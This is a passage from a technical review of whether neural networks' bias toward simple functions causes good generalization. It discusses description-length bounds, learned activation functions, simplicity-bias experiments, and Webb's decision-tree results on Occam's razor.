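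Suppose a good rule has a short description and is wrong on 10% of inputs, while each rule in a long list of bad rules is wrong on 40% of inputs, independently of the others. A given bad rule gets all of 100 training labels right with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so a list of about 1.5 × 10²² bad rules should contain about one that does. Describing that rule's place in the list takes about 74 bits, while describing the exceptions to the good rule takes about 47 bits. With c = 1, the good rule has the lower total. With c = 0.5, the lucky rule counts as only 37 bits and replaces the good rule, although it will be wrong on 40% of new examples. Complex functions are so numerous, as in the tanh networks, that a weak preference for simplicity can't exclude such lucky fits.

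Zhu and Srebro calculate the highest error that this rule can approach as the training set grows. For c between 0 and 1, it is

1 − 2^(−H(q)/c),

where q is the error of the good rule. The table gives the values for two error levels.

| Factor c | Good rule wrong on 1% of inputs | Good rule wrong on 10% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 27.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.1 | 42.9% | 96.1% |

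These are worst cases over all data sources and all ways of assigning description lengths. In the hard cases that Zhu and Srebro construct, the good rule's errors are not just random label noise. When they are, the learned rule's error with c = 1 eventually falls to the good rule's, though there is no guarantee of how soon. What happens in that case with c below 1 is an open question. The choice of description language also matters. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) study a learner that returns the shortest program that fits every training label, including the noisy ones. Its error is still bounded. If a short rule is wrong on 10% of inputs, the learner's error is guaranteed to approach at most 27.8%, which is also the general rule's worst case at c = 1.

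The formula gives an error of zero when q = 0, so it can't directly explain the losses on Boolean functions, whose labels had no noise. Changing c doesn't affect a learner that always returns the simplest rule that fits the training data perfectly, because multiplying all description lengths by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. But the trained tanh networks behaved more like random draws from the functions that fit the data, with simple functions more probable. Weakening the bias toward simple functions makes each draw more likely to be one of the many complex functions, even without noise.

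Functions that fit the training data by luck usually differ from one training run to the next, so they add variance to the predictions on both familiar and shifted data. As with ensembles, the average squared error over repeated training runs equals the squared error of their average prediction (the squared bias) plus the spread of the individual predictions around that average (the variance). A network that has learned to rely on watermarks makes much the same mistakes in every run once the watermarks become misleading, so its loss after a shift is mainly bias.

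*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically that, for very wide networks trained on a fixed set of examples, variance grows as the test inputs move further from the training inputs, because the training data constrain the predictions less there. A weaker simplicity bias would therefore be expected to do more harm on unusual inputs than on familiar ones. However, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) found that harder shifts need not raise the variance in a model that trains only a linear layer on top of random features, although they do raise the bias, and also the total error if label noise is not too large.

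Averaging several training runs can help tell the two causes apart, because it cancels errors that go in opposite directions across runs (variance) but not errors that every run makes (bias). Ramé and colleagues average the networks' weights instead of their predictions, which has nearly the same effect when the weights are close together. This improved accuracy on shifts that mainly introduced unfamiliar inputs, but it failed on coloured digits when the link between colour and label was reversed.

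## Tasks where more complex functions give better accuracy

Weakening the simplicity bias of tanh networks reduced accuracy most on simple target functions and little on very complex ones. But on some tasks, networks biased toward more complex functions are more accurate.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open

More complex functions must give better accuracy on some tasks. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that always picked the simplest function that fits the training data and one that always picked the most complex would both average 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all binary classification problems. Each would be more accurate than the other on some of those problems.

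Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) that this average is a poor guide to practice because nearly all the problems it covers have no pattern to learn. The probability that a random list of n bits has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). So at most about one in 524,000 of the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than its list of 128 outputs.

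Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a range of tabular datasets, and for most datasets the labels took up far less space than random ones would. They also tested convolutional networks on tables, for example of ad clicks and flight delays, by turning each row into an image with one pixel per column. The networks generalized well, even though they are designed for images whose neighbouring pixels are related and these pixels were not.

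A guarantee based on simplicity accounts for most of this performance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is roughly the length of the compressed network in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and trains on 50,000 examples, the true error is at most 8.3 percentage points above the training error when δ is 5%.

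This reply concerns what real tasks have in common, and doesn't show that the simplicity bias has the right strength for each task, since a network can do far better than chance on a tabular dataset and still lose to another method. A rule with a short description can also be hard for a network to learn. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, which spend a limited amount of computation on each input, can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well.

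### Modulo arithmetic

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues tested a rule that is short to describe but whose output varies rapidly. Each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label is 1 if their sum leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M, and 0 otherwise. As one number goes from 0 to 15, the pattern of labels repeats 1.6 times with M = 10, 2.3 times with M = 7 and 4 times with M = 4.

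ReLU networks solved only the version with the lowest frequency, M = 10. On the other two, they could reach perfect training accuracy but then failed on new inputs, so poor optimization can't explain the failure.

Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues had tuned the prefactor. With the Gaussian activation, the best prefactor rose with the frequency of the target. Accuracy on the coloured digits had also peaked at an intermediate prefactor, but that was a single task. A peak that moves with the target's complexity is better evidence that the complexity a network is biased towards should match the target's.

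The modulo results are evidence against a preference for low frequencies, but not against a preference for short programs. The rule with M = 4 resembles the toy function that copies the last bit, which compresses well but has high Fourier complexity.

### Learning an activation function for each task

In the modulo tests, the experimenters knew in advance that the target varied rapidly. In their 2025 study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues instead used an optimizer to search for the activation function that generalized best, without specifying how complex the result should be. They define an activation function by its heights at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. It can therefore be smooth, jagged or periodic. The search repeats three steps:

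1. Draw new random weights, and split off random parts of the training data for training and for validation.
2. Train the weights on the first part while keeping the activation function fixed.
3. Measure the loss on the validation part, and adjust the heights to reduce it.

The search stops when validation performance gets worse. The researchers then train a new network in the usual way, keeping the activation function fixed. Drawing new weights and data in every round prevents the search from finding a function that suits only one network.

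The search is slow because each round trains a network from scratch. To save time, Teney and colleagues use narrow networks and short training runs at first. They also repeat the search with different settings, starting either from ReLU or from a function that is zero everywhere, and keep the result with the best validation accuracy.

They measured complexity only afterwards, using total variation. Before adding up the changes in output along a path, they subtracted the straight line between the outputs at the path's two ends, so a linear function scores zero. This addresses the part of Chang and colleagues' objection about steep lines, but the score still grows if all outputs grow.

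### The same images as classification and regression

Teney and colleagues first trained fully connected networks to classify images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The learned activation functions were slightly better than ReLU on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and no better on the other two datasets. Searches that started from ReLU produced a curve very similar to GELU, an existing hand-designed function. Searches that started from zero produced wave-like functions unlike any common activation, but these did no better than ReLU.

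Accuracy also showed no clear correlation with complexity among the classification networks, so extra complexity barely improved accuracy on this task. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on ReLU and similar functions through trial and error, largely while optimizing performance on images.

The results changed when the same networks had to predict each image's class number. Each network had a single output trained with squared error, and the class with the nearest number counted as its prediction. This turns the same images into a harder regression task. In CIFAR-10, cars are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so the output has to change by almost its full range between two similar kinds of picture. A network that can't distinguish a car from a truck minimizes its expected squared error by outputting 5, the number for dogs.

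The table gives percent accuracy on the regression task for networks with four hidden layers.

| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
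| Learned on all four | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

Each learned activation function was more accurate than ReLU on the dataset it was learned for, by 1.2 points on Fashion-MNIST at the least and 11.2 points on SVHN at the most. The networks with learned activations computed more complex functions than the ReLU networks, and accuracy rose with complexity.

The other entries show that an activation function tuned to one task can lower accuracy on another. Functions learned on a different dataset lowered accuracy on MNIST by 12 to 19 points, and only 4 of the 12 transfers between datasets beat ReLU. On SVHN, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy even at the same level of complexity, so total variation doesn't capture everything the search improved.

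Part of the gain may come from fitting the training data better. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer, accuracy averaged over ten runs was 53.1% with ReLU and 57.2% with a learned activation. When Teney and colleagues chose the activation only to reduce the training loss, accuracy was 56.7%, which is 3.6 of the 4.1 points gained. They kept each network from the training step with the best validation accuracy, so the networks may not have fit the training data equally well. The regression results are therefore harder to interpret than the modulo results, where the ReLU networks fit the training set perfectly.

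### Tables of data

Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tabular data, where each column holds a different kind of information. A decision tree classifies an example by checking one column at a time, so its answer can change abruptly when a value crosses a threshold. Teney and colleagues suspected that the smoothness of ReLU networks puts them at a disadvantage, because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can completely change the correct answer.

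On 16 real datasets with two classes each, ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than boosted trees, a method that combines many decision trees. Replacing ReLU with a learned activation removed the gap, and so did a tanh activation with a tuned prefactor. The best networks sometimes beat the trees. They used input activation functions, which apply a separate learned function to each column before the data enter an ordinary network. The researchers tuned the learning rate and similar settings for ReLU and reused them for the learned activations, so more careful tuning doesn't explain the learned activations' advantage.

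Teney and colleagues plotted the functions that the models learned on a dataset of electricity prices. The ReLU network learned the smoothest function. The network with input activation functions learned the most complex one, with sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, much like those of the trees. When they randomly changed this network's trained weights, its functions became even more complex. Complex functions are therefore common in its weight space, which makes training more likely to find them.

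Accuracy peaked at a different complexity for each tabular dataset, and on some, low complexity was best and ReLU did quite well. Learned activations helped more on datasets where the peak was at a higher complexity. This is compatible with what Goldblum and colleagues found by turning tables into images. A simplicity bias can explain why a network does far better than chance on a table, but too strong a bias can explain why it still loses to a decision tree.

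Besides changing complexity, the input activation functions treat each column separately, as a tree does. This could improve accuracy even if the network's functions were no more irregular overall.

### Arithmetic and grokking

The largest gains came on 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 27 or combining two permutations. Addition modulo 27 has 27² = 729 pairs of numbers, and the networks trained on 80% of them and had to predict the results for the rest.

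| Activation function | Average accuracy over the 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 19.9% |
| Learned on a single task (average of 22 functions) | 54.0% |
| Learned on all tasks together | 61.5% |

Teney and colleagues tested each of the 22 single-task functions on all 22 tasks. The 54.0% is the average over all combinations, so the functions often helped on tasks other than their own.

On addition modulo 27, the network with a learned activation converged about ten times faster than the ReLU network. This nearly eliminated grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking results from a mismatch between the task and the network's inductive bias.

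The functions learned for modular addition look like sine waves, which help because they repeat. Suppose a unit gives the numbers a and b the weights 2πa/27 and 2πb/27, adds them and applies a sine. Its output, sin(2π(a + b)/27), is the same for a sum of 35 as for a sum of 8, as addition modulo 27 requires. A ReLU network has to build this repetition out of many units. The advantage depends on the wave having the right frequency, so an equally irregular function with the wrong frequency would probably not help much.

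These averages may understate the accuracy ReLU networks can reach, because training lasted at most 60,000 steps without weight decay and some of them might have generalized later. Some networks with learned activations lost test accuracy during long training, whereas ReLU networks that had generalized stayed accurate.

### When a simple feature is not the best one

Teney and colleagues also tested whether the activation function affects which feature a network uses. They combined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph in each image, and both predicted the label in training. A ReLU network relied on the digit, so its accuracy was only 10%, the level of chance, on test images where only the photograph predicted the label.

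They then learned one activation function for each part, using validation images in which only that part was predictive. Each function made the network rely more on the corresponding part. Training with the function learned for photographs still gave lower accuracy than training on data where only the photographs were predictive, and with enough training the network came to rely mainly on the digit again. Ensembles trained to disagree can be used to search for an alternative feature without labels that identify it, but learning these activation functions requires such labels from the start.

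A preference for simple features can also lower accuracy on data similar to the training data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset with 50 features. One is simple but noisy. In 90% of examples it is clearly positive for one class and clearly negative for the other, and in the other 10% it lies near zero and has no relation to the label. A single threshold on this feature is therefore right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 features predicts the label perfectly, but the two classes alternate in seven bands along it, so separating them takes six thresholds.

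Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks of six sizes on data with one noisy feature and 49 banded features. The networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data, but only between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test data. Randomizing the noisy feature reduced accuracy to about 50%, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the banded features. When the researchers removed the noisy feature, the same amount of data was enough for the networks to learn the banded features and reach 100% test accuracy. Badly chosen settings are an unlikely explanation for the lower test accuracy, because the researchers had already searched for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

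This bias is stronger than the one in the compression formula of Marty and colleagues. When the noisy feature is near zero, each label takes one bit to encode, which averages 0.1 bits per label across all examples, or 10,000 bits for 100,000 examples. A rule with six thresholds doesn't need these bits, so an ideal compressor would switch to it with enough data. Networks trained with SGD didn't switch, even though they could learn the better rule when the easier one was absent.

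Shah and colleagues designed their artificial data so that the simplest feature would be inferior. They show that a simplicity bias can lower accuracy on new data from the same source, but not how often this happens with real data.

The training accuracies also show that the learned functions were not simple overall. The noisy feature can predict only about 95% of the training labels, so the networks must have memorized most of the other examples as exceptions to a simple rule.

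### Repeating the harder examples

*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar problem. In the paper's theoretical model, every example has a feature that a network learns slowly, and most also have one that it learns quickly. In one toy dataset, the fast feature is missing from 10% of examples, so a network that uses it alone would again be right about 95% of the time. The network tends to memorize the examples that lack the fast feature instead of learning the slow feature from them.

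Gradient descent provably learns the fast feature first in a small convolutional network. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an optimizer that moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. SAM also learns the fast feature first, but the two features develop more evenly.

Their own method, USEFUL, aims for the same effect by changing the training data:

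1. Train the network briefly, then divide the examples of each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
2. Add a second copy of every example in the cluster with the higher average loss.
3. Restart training from the initial weights on the enlarged dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the method duplicates roughly 30% of the images, so these images and their copies make up about 46% of the training set. The duplicated images often show small or partly hidden objects, while the others are clear examples of their class.

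USEFUL lowered test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three other image datasets, with both SGD and SAM. It also worked with convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a fully connected network. Copying randomly chosen images helped considerably less, so longer training alone does not explain the gain. All of these gains were on in-distribution test data.

Nguyen and colleagues use "simplicity bias" in a different sense, to mean the uneven speed at which a network learns features. Reducing it need not make the learned function more complex, so their result does not necessarily contradict the losses from larger random weights and from pretraining on random labels. Their method gave networks with a smaller sum of absolute weights and flatter minima than ordinary SGD did. Neither property measures function complexity directly, but they give no sign that the functions became more irregular.

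The functions may even have become simpler. A network that uses only the fast feature has to store the examples that feature doesn't fit as exceptions, and each exception makes its function less regular. If the network also learns the slow feature, it needs fewer exceptions, so its function as a whole can be more regular.

Larger random weights make complex functions of all kinds more probable, and most of those have nothing to do with the task. USEFUL instead repeats the harder examples, which directs the network towards patterns that do predict the label. Both results can therefore be correct, and the gain from USEFUL is not evidence that irregular functions classify images better.

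In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) treat easy solutions to hard problems as generally suspect. They first train a very small network, then train a large one with each image weighted by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label. An image with p = 0.99 therefore counts a fiftieth as much as one with p = 0.5.

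They tested this on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, after adding an artificial mark to 30% of the training images to reveal their class. The weighting improved accuracy on test images that carried the mark of the wrong class but slightly reduced it on familiar data. Some loss is to be expected, because the mark is a useful clue on familiar images and the method also gives less weight to easy images without a mark. USEFUL, in contrast, keeps every easy image at full weight.

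## Whether these experiments show that simplicity causes good generalization

Pushing a network away from simple functions lowers accuracy on some tasks and raises it on others. Anyone who takes the losses as evidence that simplicity causes good generalization relies on four premises:

1. The intervention makes the learned function more complex.
2. It changes nothing else that matters for accuracy.
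3. Accuracy falls.
4. It falls because the function is more complex.

A classifier's test accuracy depends only on the labels it assigns to the test inputs. Large weights or poor optimization can therefore lower accuracy only by leading training to a less accurate function, and the dispute is over what makes that function less accurate. Complexity can't fully explain it, because reversing every output of a Boolean function leaves its LZ complexity unchanged but turns an accuracy of 90% into 10%. Complexity affects accuracy only in combination with the true rule and with the training examples, which exclude most functions.

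### Whether the functions are more complex

Few experimenters measured the complexity of their networks after training. Mingard and colleagues did so for their Boolean networks, and Teney and colleagues for their learned activation functions. The evidence of complexity is only indirect for networks first trained on random labels and for ensembles trained to disagree.

Whether complexity appears to increase also depends on the measure, since a rapidly repeating rule can score high on Fourier complexity and low on LZ complexity. Researchers report close correlations among the measures in random networks, but functions that vary rapidly yet regularly are probably rare there. Teney and colleagues also note in *Neural Redshift* that each activation function leaves distinctive patterns in a network's outputs that none of their measures captures.

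### What else changes with complexity

A confound is anything that changes along with complexity and could lower accuracy by itself. Poor optimization is the easiest confound to exclude, because the experimenter can limit the comparison to networks that fit the training set perfectly, as Mingard and colleagues did. The coloured-digit and regression experiments lacked this control.

Signal propagation, meaning how differences between inputs grow or shrink from layer to layer, is harder to separate from complexity. In a wide tanh network, each layer multiplies the squared distance between the signals of two nearly identical inputs by about

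χ = σ_w² × average of tanh′(z)²,

where z is a unit's summed input and each weight has a standard deviation of σ_w divided by the square root of the layer's width. Without biases, χ settles at about 1 for σ_w = 1 and about 4.5 for σ_w = 8. Ten layers with χ = 4.5 multiply the squared distance by about 3.4 million, provided that it starts out small enough. During training, gradients pass through the same layers in the opposite direction, and their squared size grows by the same factor. Larger weights therefore make random functions more irregular and gradients less stable at the same time.

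Test error on images rose steadily with σ_w and with depth. That pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but instability also increases with both settings, so the pattern doesn't show whether instability or the loss of simplicity caused the errors. The success of ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization is ambiguous for a similar reason, since each makes training numerically easier and also creates a simplicity bias. Researchers mostly credit the numerical benefits, but Teney and colleagues argue in *Neural Redshift* that the simplicity bias may also have contributed.

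Better evidence comes from calculations that involve no gradients. Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of their trained networks from the prior of untrained ones. If unstable gradients had pushed the σ_w = 8 networks towards unusually complex functions, the trained networks should have been more complex than predicted, but the predicted and actual distributions looked similar. Mingard and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison over many datasets and architectures, in which SGD reached functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling of the weights would. These predictions cover how complex the learned functions are, but not how many errors functions of a given complexity make.

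A direct test would use guess-and-check, which uses no gradients, on networks with a weaker simplicity bias and record their accuracies. Teney and colleagues tried something close to this on a network with no preferred frequency, but they reported only that the search failed.

Networks that all classify the training set correctly can also have different margins. The margin of an example is the amount by which the score of its correct class exceeds the highest other score. Many theories of generalization link large margins, corrected for the size of the weights, to low test error. Mingard and colleagues stopped training as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, and networks with small and large weights may have had different margins at that point. None of the experiments that raised complexity held margins equal.

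However, complexity might cause errors by making margins small. An intricate boundary has to pass close to many training points, as it did in the experiment with two clouds, so small changes to those points change the predicted class. Small margins would then be a step between complexity and error rather than a rival cause. Comparing networks of different complexity but equal margins could help distinguish these two possibilities.

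Mingard and colleagues' complexity limit avoids most of these problems because it left the training of the networks unchanged. It also improved the unbiased learner, which has no weights, gradients or margins.

| Intervention | Complexity after training | Equal training fit | Signal propagation excluded | Targets of different complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger weights, Boolean functions | LZ complexity | Yes | Partly, by the prediction from the prior | Yes |
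| Complexity limit, Boolean functions | LZ complexity | Yes, at or above the target's complexity | Yes | No |
| Larger weights, images | Critical sample ratio | Yes | No | Partly, by corrupted labels |
| Prefactor, coloured digits | Measured only before training | No | No | No |
| Prefactor, modulo arithmetic | Measured only before training | Yes, for the failing ReLU networks | No | Yes |
| No preferred frequency | Judged by eye | Yes | Yes, with one hidden layer | No |
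| Start from random labels | Indirect evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Poisoned loss | Judged by eye | Yes | At the start | No |
| Jacobian penalty | Jacobian norm | No | At the start | No |
| Scaled normalization in CLIP | Frequency ratio | Not reported | No | No |
| Disagreeing ensembles | Not measured | Roughly | At the start | No |
| Learned activations | Total variation | No | No | Yes |

"At the start" means the altered networks began with the same architecture and kind of weights as ordinary ones. The poisoned loss does well in several columns, but it has its own confound because it directly rewards wrong answers. The Jacobian penalty lowers complexity instead of raising it.

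### Losses that depend on the target

If large weights or unusual activations simply damaged a network, they should lower its accuracy on every target. Mingard and colleagues found that the disadvantage of the σ_w = 8 networks shrank as the targets became more complex, but this does not rule out general damage. The disadvantage would shrink whatever its cause, because even the σ_w = 1 networks do poorly on very complex targets. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so networks already close to that rate have little accuracy left to lose.

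Cases where pushing a network away from simple solutions improves accuracy are more informative, because damage to training can't explain the improvement. On modulo arithmetic, networks with Gaussian activations and a large prefactor succeeded where ReLU networks failed, and the best prefactor rose with the frequency of the target.

Such gains also mean that the third premise holds only for some interventions and targets. Even where accuracy falls, almost any change to a well-tuned network could cause a drop as small as the one in the fine-tuned CLIP transformer.

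### Equal complexity and unequal accuracy on house numbers

If an intervention affects accuracy only by changing complexity, networks with the same complexity should be equally accurate on average with or without it. On the SVHN house-number dataset, however, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy at the same total variation.

The search for activation functions may also have improved other aspects of the inductive bias, which is the explanation Teney and colleagues favour. This would be unsurprising, since the search selects for low validation loss rather than for any level of complexity.

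Two other explanations are possible. The learned activations may have helped the networks fit their training data, as they did on Fashion-MNIST, where activations chosen only for training loss gave most of the gain. Or total variation may be a poor measure of the kind of complexity that matters. It is measured along straight paths between two training images, and most points on such a path are blends of two photographs, which never occur in the test set. Two networks could vary equally on blends and behave differently on real house numbers. Only under this last explanation could complexity still account for the difference, and a better measure might show that it does.

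The Boolean experiment can't provide a similar test for the target where Mingard and colleagues looked for overlap, because the two kinds of network learned functions in separate ranges of LZ complexity. More moderate values of σ_w might produce enough overlap to compare the networks at equal complexity.

### Adding branches to decision trees

Decision tree researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s. Many expected that if two trees classified the training examples equally well, the smaller one would usually be more accurate on new examples. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested this by enlarging trees without changing how they classified any training example.

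Webb started from decision trees built by C4.5, a widely used program that stops dividing the data once the tree fits the training examples well enough. This can leave large regions that contain no training examples and whose labels are a by-product of where the program cut. In one of Webb's illustrations, each example has two values, A and B. C4.5 cuts only at A = 5 and labels everything below the cut positive, because the three training examples there are positive. But all five examples with B above 5 are negative. No training example lies in the corner where A is below 5 and B is above 5, so the training data don't directly determine that corner's label.

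Webb's program, C4.5X, compares the evidence for the possible labels with the estimate

(P + 1)/(T + 2),

where T is the number of training examples in a region and P is the number that have the label in question. The three positive examples give 4/5 = 0.80 and the five negative ones 6/7 = 0.86, so the program adds a branch that labels the corner negative. The reasoning behind this is that similar examples usually belong to the same class.

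Webb randomly split each of 13 datasets into 80% training and 20% test data, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives average results for some of the unpruned trees, from which C4.5 had not removed any branches.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original tree | Accuracy, added branches | Nodes, original tree | Nodes, added branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 72.8% | 74.4% | 66.7 | 100.2 |
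| Glass type | 74.0% | 75.3% | 43.0 | 69.7 |
| Pima diabetes | 70.2% | 71.3% | 164.8 | 238.8 |
| New thyroid | 89.9% | 90.1% | 14.7 | 23.4 |
| Hypothyroid | 99.51% | 99.46% | 29.4 | 47.5 |

The trees typically grew by about half. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of 26 comparisons (13 datasets, each with pruned and unpruned trees) and fell significantly in two, both on the hypothyroid data. The gains were small, at most 1.6 points, and the 100 random divisions of each dataset overlap heavily, so the significance tests are too likely to give false positives. Still, average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets, which would be surprising if larger trees were generally less accurate.

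This is a stricter match than a zero-error fit, because the two trees agree on every training example, including those that both get wrong. The trees also have no gradients that could differ. The measure of complexity is weaker, because node count depends on how a rule is written. Webb points out that "20 to 40" and "20 to 30 or 30 to 40" are the same rule at different lengths. His added branches do change predictions, but he did not measure how irregular the resulting functions were.

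Webb also stresses that his results don't support complexity for its own sake. C4.5X adds a branch only where nearby examples justify it, and on eight of the 13 datasets it did better starting from pruned trees than from unpruned ones. USEFUL, the method that repeats harder examples, is similarly selective.

In 1996, Webb attributed the gain to the extra branches reducing bias by more than they increased variance. In *Decision tree grafting*, Webb later compared the effect to bagging, which reduces variance by averaging many trees trained on resampled data. If the later explanation is right, the added complexity lowered variance. In the tanh networks, however, a weaker simplicity bias made the predictions more variable. The effect of complexity on variance therefore seems to depend on how the model is made more complex.

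### Replies to Webb

One reply, *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (2001), rejects node count as the measure of simplicity and proposes using the length of the message needed to describe a tree. It reports that with this measure the experiments support the preference for simplicity. Webb had anticipated part of this reply. The usual forms of message-length learning would not add his branches, because each branch adds bits to the message without making the training examples easier to describe. A preference for short messages may be good on the whole, but it doesn't explain the accuracy that his trees gained.

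Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled decision trees that fit the training data in many real domains and found that the smaller ones tended to be more accurate. The correlation was statistically significant in most domains. This is compatible with Webb's result, because most ways of making a tree larger may harm it even though some carefully chosen additions help. Similarly, random complexity could mostly hurt networks even though an activation function fitted to the task can help.

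With decision trees too, whether a preference for simplicity helps depends on the true rule. Webb describes experiments from 1995 in which Murphy varied the complexity of that rule. A preference for small or large trees worked well when it matched the size of the tree that best described the rule.

### Two versions of Occam's razor

Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, distinguished two claims that are both called Occam's razor. One is that simplicity is a goal in itself, mainly because people understand simple models more easily, and the other is that simpler models are more accurate. Domingos accepts the first but rejects the second, even as a rule of thumb. The losses in neural networks are relevant only to the claim about accuracy, because a network with a simple input-output function can still have millions of weights that nobody can interpret.

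Domingos suggested that complexity often accompanies overfitting because learners that consider complex models usually try more models. Suppose a bad rule is wrong on 40% of inputs. The probability that it fits 20 training examples by luck is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. But a learner that tries 10,000 independent rules of this kind has about a 31% chance of finding at least one that fits, even if all the rules are equally complex. Domingos's *Beyond Occam's Razor* therefore estimates a rule's error from the search that led to it, so the same rule can have different expected errors depending on how a learner found it.

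*An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification* (Zahálka and Zelezný, 2011) tested this hypothesis with polynomial models on 30 datasets. The results supported Domingos at the 5% significance level, but Zahálka and Zelezný found it hard to vary the number of models a learner tries independently of the models' complexity.

The same difficulty affects the tanh experiments. SGD doesn't test functions one at a time, but the spread of the prior plays a similar part. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 makes the typical function more complex, but it also spreads the prior over far more functions, which increases the number that the network might plausibly learn. The measured errors don't show which change is responsible for the lower accuracy.

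### Simplicity, a match, or something else

The losses are compatible with three conclusions about what makes networks generalize. One is that simplicity itself does, so the simpler of two functions that fit the training data should usually generalize better. The accuracy gains on modulo arithmetic and tabular data show that this does not hold for every task. It could still hold for most tasks that people care about, and Mingard and colleagues argue for something close to this. They argue that the simplicity bias helps because real data are structured, but they accept that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

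A match between a network's preferred complexity and the target's does not guarantee good generalization, though it accounts for the losses on simple targets, the gains on complex ones, and the change in the best prefactor from task to task. Teney and colleagues call such a match "hardly sufficient." In the Boolean experiments, for example, the five-bit functions that repeat 0011 and 1001 have the same LZ complexity, since both lists split into four words in each direction. But networks with σ_w = 1 generalized better on the 0011 function when trained on 16 examples.

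The theory of very wide networks describes the match more precisely. The kernel of such a network assigns a strength to each of a set of basic functions, and the network generalizes well when the target consists mainly of functions with high strength. This condition doesn't involve complexity, so a match in complexity would be a rough stand-in for a match between the network's prior and the particular function it has to learn. The theory doesn't explain why the two kinds of match so often occur together. Mingard and colleagues propose that they do because real data is simple.

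The remaining possibility is that simplicity accompanies some other property that does the work. Webb suggests generality or prior probability, and Domingos the number of models tried. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, an online note, proposes scarcity. It imagines numbering all possible rules and keeping only those with the numbers m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of training examples. These rules are anything but simple, but there are few of them. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such primes, and the probability that some rule on the list fits every example despite being wrong on at least 1% of inputs is at most

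168 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

A perfect fit by one of these baroque rules is therefore good evidence that the rule is accurate.

The complexity limit could also have worked just by shortening the list of candidate functions. Suppose a learner had a list of 2⁷⁰ seven-bit functions drawn at random, most of them highly irregular, plus the target. Each wrong function would fit 100 training examples with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the expected number of wrong functions that fit would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one billionth. The learner would almost certainly find the target, even with no preference for simplicity.

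Simplicity matters when nobody has added the target to the list. A list of 2⁷⁰ functions drawn at random from the 2¹²⁸ possible ones has only about a 3 in 10¹⁸ chance of containing the target. A list of simple functions is far more likely to contain it if real rules tend to be simple. On this view, a perfect fit is trustworthy because the list is short, and some function on the list is likely to fit because real rules tend to be simple.

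To tell whether networks generalize well because they favour simple functions or because they favour only a few functions, an experimenter would need networks strongly biased toward a small set of complex functions, and would test them on targets inside and outside that set. Pointing's quantum networks that favoured parity and the sine-like activations that Teney and colleagues learned for modular addition both come close. In each case, the networks did well on a rule that their bias favoured, even though the rule was complex by at least one measure. Neither experiment included equally complex targets that the bias did not favour, so neither shows whether complexity matters beyond the match between bias and target.
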